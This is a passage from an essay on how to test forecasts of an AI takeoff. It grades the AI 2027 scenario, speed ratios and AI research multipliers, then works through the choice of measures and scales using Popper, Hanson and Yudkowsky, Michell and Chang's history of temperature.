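There are sensible reasons for grouping, but the choice affects the forecast. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and last until mid-2029. At 84 per cent it would begin in spring 2027, and at 58 per cent in spring 2028. AI Futures Project also expects computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, so it moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

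*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment written around the start of October 2025, is more generous and puts progress about one month behind the scenario. A one-month delay over six months would be a pace of 83 per cent. The grade also depends on how strictly one reads the scenario's qualitative predictions, most of which the project considers on schedule. One of these is that coding agents take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. The forecasters saw little such use, but counted the prediction as right in spirit because agents had become more autonomous. That judgement is fair, although the forecasters were grading their own prediction.

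Even if every step predicted for 2025 happened, the takeoff itself would remain largely untested, because someone who expects AI research to stall once coding is automated could accept all of those steps. The project guessed that people would find it hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

### Fixing the measure

Some forecasts use a published measure, which leaves the grader much less to interpret. In a survey about 2025, respondents predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year would be 88 per cent, and it was 81 per cent. They also predicted the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, and the actual figure was about twice their prediction.

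Dated milestones and speed ratios may still fail to distinguish the theories. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards it. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and the company Mechanize. No benchmark score could settle their dispute, since they disagree about what the score means.

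The same difficulty arises within a single project. AI Futures Project used METR's time horizon to describe progress at the speed of AI 2027. In the model it used in 2025, a central path has AI succeeding 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In its newer model, a path adjusted to the same scenario has a horizon of about a year by then, roughly seventeen times as long. A two-month horizon at that date would therefore be well ahead of schedule under the earlier model and well behind under the newer one.

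An error in a graph had a similar effect on the grading for 2025. METR's 80 per cent horizon grew at 0.66 times the predicted pace when measured against the path the project originally published, which contained the error, and at 1.04 times when measured against a corrected path. The horizon was the same in both cases, so the correction alone moved progress from well behind the forecast to slightly ahead of it.

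### The research that nobody did

Speed ratios seem to offer a way to test feedback, the central claim in most theories of takeoff. AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. A forecaster can estimate that people alone would need six years to get from one milestone to the next, assume a multiplier of three, and predict that the step will take two years. In the scenario, the multiplier for research on AI software reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

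To check a multiplier, one has to know how fast the same researchers would have progressed without AI, and a company that uses AI everywhere has no record of that. Experiments can supply the comparison for small tasks. METR randomly allowed or forbade experienced open-source programmers to use AI tools on each task, and found that the work took longer with the tools of early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed. Such estimates vary widely. A commenter on the project's grading pointed out that the figures in Anthropic's model card for Claude Opus 4.6 range from a 30 per cent speed-up to a 700 per cent one, or from 1.3 to 8 times as fast.

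Even an accurate measure of how much faster coding has become can't be used as the speedup for research as a whole, because the rest of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, limits the gain (Amdahl's law). If coding takes up 40 per cent of a project, doubling the speed of coding makes the whole project only 1.25 times as fast.

The METR trial also changed the grading of AI 2027. AI Futures Project didn't know of the trial when it wrote the scenario, and later concluded that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. Its revised estimate of the multiplier for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so the forecast for the multiplier received a very poor mark. But AI Futures Project believes that the multiplier rose significantly during 2025, and says that its level remains very uncertain. A forecast of the change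 might have done much better than a forecast of the level.

Anthropic has such a criterion, a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress attributable to AI. "Twofold" sets a definite threshold, but "sustained" needs a specified period, and "attributable to AI" needs an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before doesn't settle whether the criterion was met, because it compares two periods and other things changed between them. If more staff and computing power would have sped up progress by a factor of 1.5 anyway, AI contributed a factor of about 1.3, well short of twofold. But if ideas were getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed to 0.8 of its old pace, AI contributed a factor of about 2.4, which exceeds the threshold.

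This weakens speed ratios as a test of feedback, but a large enough ratio would still be convincing. If a company made ten years' worth of progress in one year with the same staff and computers, the ordinary course of research could not plausibly explain it. The uncertainty matters most at ratios near two, where the first signs of a takeoff would appear.

### When each milestone comes sooner than the last

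The intervals between milestones depend on which milestones people choose, yet people often take shrinking intervals as a sign of acceleration. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles at a constant pace, every six months, and three observers start counting when it reaches one hour.

| Milestones | Months between them |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours | 6, 6, 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours | 6, 3.5, 2.5 |
| 1, 2, 8 and 64 hours | 6, 12, 18 |

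The observers see steady progress, acceleration and a slowdown, respectively, in the same systems. Choosing milestones has the same effect as choosing a scale, because anyone who compares the intervals between them treats the steps as equal.

Real lists of milestones have this feature too. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the company's announcement lists four mathematics tests by how long their problems take the best people: 0.1 minutes for school word problems, then 1, 10 and 100 minutes for harder contests, ending with the IMO. Each time is ten times the one before, so if AI mastered the tests at regular intervals, the length of the problems it could solve, in minutes, would grow exponentially. Adding a test with 50-minute problems would split the last interval into two shorter ones.

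Adding that test wouldn't change the time between the 10-minute test and the 100-minute one, or the ratio of that time to a predicted time. Someone who expects acceleration can therefore predict a date for each milestone, or predict that AI-assisted researchers will complete a later step in a smaller fraction of the time that people alone would need. Neither prediction depends on the steps being equal, but the second still requires an estimate of how long people alone would have taken.

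## Must the measure be named before the evidence comes in?

A forecaster who predicts dates can do without a scale, but one who predicts the shape of AI's growth can't. "Capability will grow exponentially" could mean any of three things:

- **Some measure:** growth will be exponential on at least one reasonable measure.
- **A named measure:** growth will be exponential on this measure, named now.
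- **Every measure of a kind:** growth will be exponential on all measures that fit a stated description.

Suppose that the best AI system each year has the following invented record.

| Year | Problems solved, out of 100 | Problems solved per dollar | Longest task, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 60 |

Only problems per dollar grew exponentially. The number of problems solved rose by ten a year, and the longest task grew by a larger factor each time. A forecaster who predicted exponential growth in some measure was therefore right, but one who predicted it in every measure in this table was wrong. A forecaster who named a single measure was right only if it was problems per dollar.

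The claim that AI progress will look exponential on at least one measure rules out less as people invent more measures. If each measure has a 10 per cent chance of looking exponential by luck, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of twenty independent measures will. The chance that three independent measures all will is only 0.1 per cent. Real measures of AI tend to move together, so the contrast is smaller in practice. But rescaling can straighten or bend any smooth rising curve, which makes the claim about at least one measure even harder to refute.

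A theory that predicts exponential growth in capability on every measure of some kind has to define that kind carefully. If it includes every rescaling of a measure, the prediction contradicts itself, because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line. If it includes only a measure and its square, the prediction adds nothing to one about the measure alone, because the square of an exponential is also exponential. The prediction is bolder than one about a single measure only if growth could have been exponential on some of the measures and not on others, as it could with scores in chemistry, law and programming.

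### Changing the claim after bad news

Suppose the forecaster in this example had named the number of problems solved as the measure and predicted that it would double every year. The prediction fails in year 2, when AI solves 30 problems instead of 40. The forecaster then says that the exam was always crude and that problems solved per dollar, which has doubled every year, is a better guide to capability.

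The forecaster may be right about the exam, but a score of 40 would have counted as a success, so no result could have counted as a failure. If half of such predictions come true, a forecaster who does this every time will have about five successes and no failures after ten predictions. The change of measure is easy to miss because the word "capability" appears in both versions of the prediction. The 2010 essay had similar freedom, since it chose a measure for each field when that field's history was already known.

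In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper noted that anyone can save a theory by adjusting its definitions after a failed test. He called such rescues conventionalist stratagems, and accepted only repairs that leave the theory at least as easy to refute as before. By this standard, the forecaster may switch to problems per dollar if they first record the failure and predict a value for the new measure, say 16 for year 4.

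### Popper on precision

Popper compared theories by what they forbid, using orbits as an example. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so any observation that refutes "all planets move in ellipses" also refutes "all planets move in circles". The reverse isn't true. The claim about circles forbids more because it is more precise. "All heavenly bodies move in circles" forbids still more because it covers more objects. Similarly, "the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by 14 points a year" forbids more than "the index will rise in a straight line", which forbids more than "the index will rise".

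He also counted how many observations it takes to refute a theory. Two points always lie on some straight line, so it takes at least three to show that a path isn't straight. It takes at least four to show that a path isn't a circle.

An exponential curve on a ratio scale has two adjustable numbers, its starting level and its growth rate, so three observations can refute it. On a scale with an arbitrary zero, the forecaster can adjust the zero as well. Suppose an index stands at 150, 155 and 165 in successive years. These numbers don't grow by a constant percentage, but if the forecaster puts the zero at 145, they become 5, 10 and 20, which double every year. Refuting the claim then takes a fourth observation that differs from 185. If the forecaster may use any rescaling at all, no number of rising scores can refute the claim.

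This is a strong argument for naming a measure, and for specifying its zero point if the claim is about percentages. However, it doesn't establish which measure to choose. For example, the claim that the average length of chatbots' answers will double every year is precise and easy to refute, but hardly anyone's view of takeoff depends on it.

### Is intelligence one thing?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether there is a suitable quantity to name. Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists the 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" among Hanson's main pieces on the dangers of AI. In the post, Hanson imagined somebody discovering a general theory of betterness, using it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and soon ruling the world. This sounds silly because people have little reason to think that better jokes, better health and better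 armies have a common cause that anyone could discover. Hanson thought "intelligence" might similarly be a word for many mental abilities that people happen to value.

A commenter called the comparison unfair. No mechanism could improve both cups of tea and planets, the commenter argued, but there could well be mechanisms that support all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and improving them would improve that behaviour generally.

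Test results partly support the commenter. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models and benchmarks. Neither pattern had to hold, and there is nothing comparable for tea and planets. But the pattern is much weaker when people take tests made for AI models, or AI models take tests made for people. Anyone proposing a theory about AI overtaking people therefore can't assume that a single scale measures both, and should specify which abilities they mean.

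Hanson had earlier criticised one candidate for the underlying quantity, Yudkowsky's "optimization power", in a 2008 debate published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Optimization power is a process's ability to produce results that would be very unlikely by chance. Natural selection has some, because random mixing of chemicals would almost never produce a cat. Hanson preferred concepts from the study of innovation and economic growth, which economists had already tested in many situations, whereas Yudkowsky's rested on a handful of events in the distant past. In a summary in the same book, Kaj Sotala also questioned where optimization power applies. Yudkowsky did not count star formation as a cumulative search of this kind, but Sotala pointed out that it too builds on what came before.

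Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext. A few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson asked why a loop of self-improving AI should take over the world when Engelbart's loop of self-improving tools had not come close.

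Yudkowsky answered partly in terms of "recursivity", or how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work. The distinction is sensible, since a better computer mouse does little to speed up the design of the next one. But without a threshold for how much recursivity a runaway needs, anyone can say that each loop that fails to run away had too little. This is why Hanson's preference for tested concepts is good advice, since economists have already had to settle what counts as more output or more research. But nobody has tested those concepts on machines that do the research themselves, so his preference is a weaker reason to expect the concepts to describe such machines.

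### Michell's charge against psychology

The psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that scientists should test whether an attribute is a quantity before they measure it. An attribute is a quantity if its differences can be added together like lengths. In his view, psychologists mostly assumed that abilities were quantities and designed tests without checking. Their scores then looked like measurements because the intervals between them came from the statistical model.

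School tests show why this matters. To follow pupils over many years, testers have to link easy tests for young children to harder ones for older children. The gaps between pupils can widen or narrow with age depending on how the tests are linked, and there is little evidence to show which method is right. The choice of method may therefore determine whether children's learning appears to speed up or slow down.

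One response is to use the Rasch model, which is simpler than Epoch's. It requires all questions to have the same slope, so an extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. Designers could try to build AI benchmarks that meet this requirement. The results might not fit the model, so data could refute the claim that the scale has equal intervals.

Even if this succeeded, the units would be equal only for answering questions of that kind, and not necessarily for the knowledge behind the answers, as with exam marks.

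Michell's argument is therefore a strong objection to claims about the growth of capability itself, but not to predictions about a named score. The prediction "The index will reach 180 by the end of 2027" can turn out to be wrong whether or not the index measures a quantity, just as a forecast of next year's average exam mark can.

### Letting history refute the curves

The opposing case is that naming a measure too early can settle the question by definition. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) compares the problem to early scientists asking why fire is hot. If someone asked them what "fire" means, it would be presumptuous to answer that it is the release of phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They would be wiser to point at the bright, hot stuff coming from the sticks, because the correct definition is part of what they are trying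 to discover.

Yudkowsky gives an example of a flawed definition. One writer defined self-improvement as an increase in an isolated system's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that could produce the system. That complexity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But the proof would rule out a runaway only if AI needed this kind of growth to invent powerful technology, and Yudkowsky thinks it obviously doesn't.

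His alternative has three steps:

1. Turn each side's view into curves that relate investment to output, precisely enough that their consequences follow by calculation.
2. State which of those curves each side thinks past observations have ruled out.
3. State any further assumptions, such as how regular the curves should be.

He says more generally that people can work out what a formal theory predicts without arguing, even while they argue about whether it is true.

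The history of computer chips shows how this could work. Suppose people always think at the same speed and chips have doubled in speed every 18 months. Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the researchers ran on the chips. The answer depends on how much thinking each doubling requires. The table compares two possibilities, with times in months.

| Doubling | Same thinking each time: people | Same thinking each time: researchers on chips | Twice the thinking each time: people | Twice the thinking each time: researchers on chips |
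|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 72 | 18 |
| Fourth | 18 | 2.3 | 144 | 18 |

Once researchers run on chips, growth stays merely exponential only if each doubling takes at least twice as much thinking as the last. But then human engineers would have seen progress slow drastically, with the fourth doubling taking twelve years. They didn't, so the historical record counts against that pattern.

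This version ignores the growing number of engineers, which we can correct for using Thorstad's figures from an earlier section. The research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or by about 14 per cent per doubling over some 21 doublings. That is far below the 100 per cent needed to prevent acceleration. Like the labour-only model of AI research, the argument assumes that thinking is the only input. Yudkowsky wouldn't trust the result as a numerical forecast.

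A sceptic in his paper complains that "difficulty" and "knowledge" are invented quantities, whereas anyone can count transistors, and would rather extend the measured trend. The reply is that if researchers thought a million times faster, they would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be odd to expect them still to need eighteen months for the next generation of chips. This is a good argument against treating a well-measured curve as a law, because measuring the wrong variable precisely doesn't help when the process behind the curve changes.

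Even so, the argument works only because its inputs and outputs have units. It doesn't define intelligence, but it counts doublings of chip speed, research effort and months. The method is much less convincing without such units. Yudkowsky also appeals to human evolution, saying that getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns only if the two steps were comparable in size. He concedes that someone might ask whether *Homo erectus* is singled out merely because it lived long enough ago to have its own species name.

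He concluded that history rules out most regular curves that would not lead to a runaway. But he listed chess ratings, scientific papers, world output and other records, and warned against expecting them all to follow one growth law. Someone could therefore easily pick the record that suits their view. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out a runaway, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it. Most people with strong views would react the same way, which is a good reason to write down which observations count against which curves before the evidence comes in.

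### Probabilities instead of refutation

Yudkowsky wanted a test that went beyond strict refutation, since a theory can lose support without being ruled out. A result favours whichever theory gave it the higher probability, as in the bet on the Mathematical Olympiad. Bayesians call the probability a theory gives to a result the theory's likelihood.

Suppose that next year's best score could fall in any of ten bands. A precise theory gives 73 per cent to one band and 3 per cent to each of the others. A vague theory gives 10 per cent to every band. No score would strictly refute either theory, but any score would be evidence against one of them. If the score lands in the 73 per cent band, the evidence favours the precise theory by 7.3 to 1. If it lands in any other band, the evidence favours the vague theory by 3.3 to 1.

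Someone who waits for the score can then explain why the theory implied it, whatever the score is. To earn the same credit as the precise theory for every possible score, this person would have had to give 73 per cent to each of the ten bands beforehand, or 730 per cent in total. Probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so a forecaster who states them in advance can't claim every outcome as a success.

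This approach also helps with rescaling. Suppose two theories each give a probability curve for next year's score, and somebody converts the scores to logarithms. Both curves change shape, but their heights at the score that occurs change by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. A comparison of errors in points or minutes can change with the scale, as the dispute over fitting a sigmoid to METR's data showed.

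A theorist who can't decide on a measure could therefore give a 60 per cent probability to steady growth on Epoch's index and 40 per cent to steady growth in the logarithm of METR's time horizon, then state probabilities for the actual scores in each case. This is a real alternative to naming one measure, but it demands more commitment because the theorist has to say what to expect on both measures.

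Some arguments never produce a likelihood. Yudkowsky discussed one such argument, that a superintelligence might benefit from discoveries no one can foresee. He noted that this argument seems impossible to defeat, which would make it insensitive to reality. He wasn't sure how people should argue about it so that they could find out if there were no such discoveries. He therefore tried to avoid relying on it for his policy proposals, which seems right.

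### How temperature got its degrees

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes a science that began without a trustworthy measure. Early thermometers relied on liquids expanding as they warmed. To divide the scale into equal degrees, their makers had to assume that the liquid expanded evenly with temperature. They couldn't check this without already having a correct thermometer.

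The choice of liquid mattered a great deal. Suppose that two thermometers, one filled with mercury and one with water, both read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, with equal divisions in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads about 26, and an alcohol thermometer marked the same way reads somewhere between the two. Just above freezing, water shrinks as it warms, so the water thermometer's readings there don't rank temperatures correctly.

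In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines. Physicists had needed imperfect thermometers to develop that theory, which they then used to correct the air thermometers.

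Chang's history is the best argument against demanding a final measure at the start. If scientists had refused to discuss temperature until someone proved that a thermometer's degrees were equal, they might never have learned how to make them equal. Researchers could imitate Regnault by splitting AI benchmarks into two groups, building an index from each, and checking whether equal gaps on one correspond to equal gaps on the other. If they don't, at least one index is wrong, though a match wouldn't prove that the units are right.

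But AI researchers have a harder task than Regnault. Good thermometers disagreed by fairly small amounts, whereas one popular measure of AI capability rises linearly and another exponentially. Everyone could use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points for temperature, but Epoch's fixed points are two models it chose by convention. Perhaps the regular relation between training compute and prediction error will one day provide a basis for a capability scale, as the theory of heat engines did for temperature, but nobody has shown how.

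The history of thermometry also doesn't justify leaving the measure unstated. A physicist in 1800 could say "50 degrees by the mercury thermometer", and others could check the claim even though the scale was imperfect. Regnault rejected mercury thermometers at high temperatures because they failed a consistency test that didn't depend on whose theory of heat would benefit. A forecaster may replace an AI index for similar reasons, but not because its result contradicted the forecast.

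### Doing without capability

Lewis holds that every available measure of AI capability measures something related to capability but not identical to it. If so, it may be better to stop arguing about capability in general. On this deflationary view, people should ask about particular outcomes and measure each in its own units. For instance, they could judge whether AI has made computer systems less safe by looking at the number of successful attacks, the price of insurance against them, the number of newly discovered flaws and the results of controlled tests. Each indicator has its problems, but people can debate them without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

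The extreme form of the view goes too far in holding that nothing lies behind the measures and that a definition of capability is only a convention. Defining musicianship as the number of notes someone can play per second would be bad, not just unusual, and people could tell that without having a better measure. They can sometimes compare the sizes of gaps too. Most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, though nobody could say how many times closer.

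To claim that progress accelerated, in the sense of bigger gains in equal times, researchers need to know only that this year's gain was bigger than last year's. They could ask judges who don't know the release dates which of two pairs of AI systems has the bigger gap in capability. Any disagreement between the judges would show up in their answers, but it might not be apparent if they judged ratios when they meant to judge differences.

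The milder version of deflation is good practice, but it narrows the theory. A theory that predicts only the number of software flaws AI will find next year is easy to test, yet its success would be little evidence about whether AI will speed up medicine or its own development. In Popper's terms, the theory gains precision and loses generality, and both affect how much it rules out. Takeoff is a claim about overwhelming effects across the world, so a theory reduced to one outcome may no longer be a theory of takeoff.

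A theorist can recover some of that reach by connecting several outcomes. For example, one could estimate a model's general ability from its mathematics and programming scores, then use that estimate to predict its score on a cybersecurity test that nobody has run yet. General ability would connect these results much as "difficulty" connects observations in the argument about chips. The theorist would have reason to believe in general ability if it repeatedly predicted new results better than the separate trends did, and could otherwise drop it and keep the separate predictions.

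### The least a theorist must settle in advance

Before the results are known, a theorist must at least state a rule that other people can use to work out how each possible result would affect the theory. The simplest way to do this is to name a measure and a growth rate. Stating probabilities for several measures also works, as does predicting a date, a speed ratio or the same result on every measure of a stated kind. Popper's argument doesn't require everyone to agree on a measure of intelligence, but a theorist who accepts Yudkowsky's argument or Chang's history still has to say what would count as failure.

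A forecaster can drop a named measure that turns out to be flawed, such as a benchmark with errors in its answer key. But the forecaster should give a reason that would also have disqualified a favourable result, and then make a new prediction that could fail. A forecaster who can only say that some better measure would have shown the expected growth has withdrawn the original prediction.
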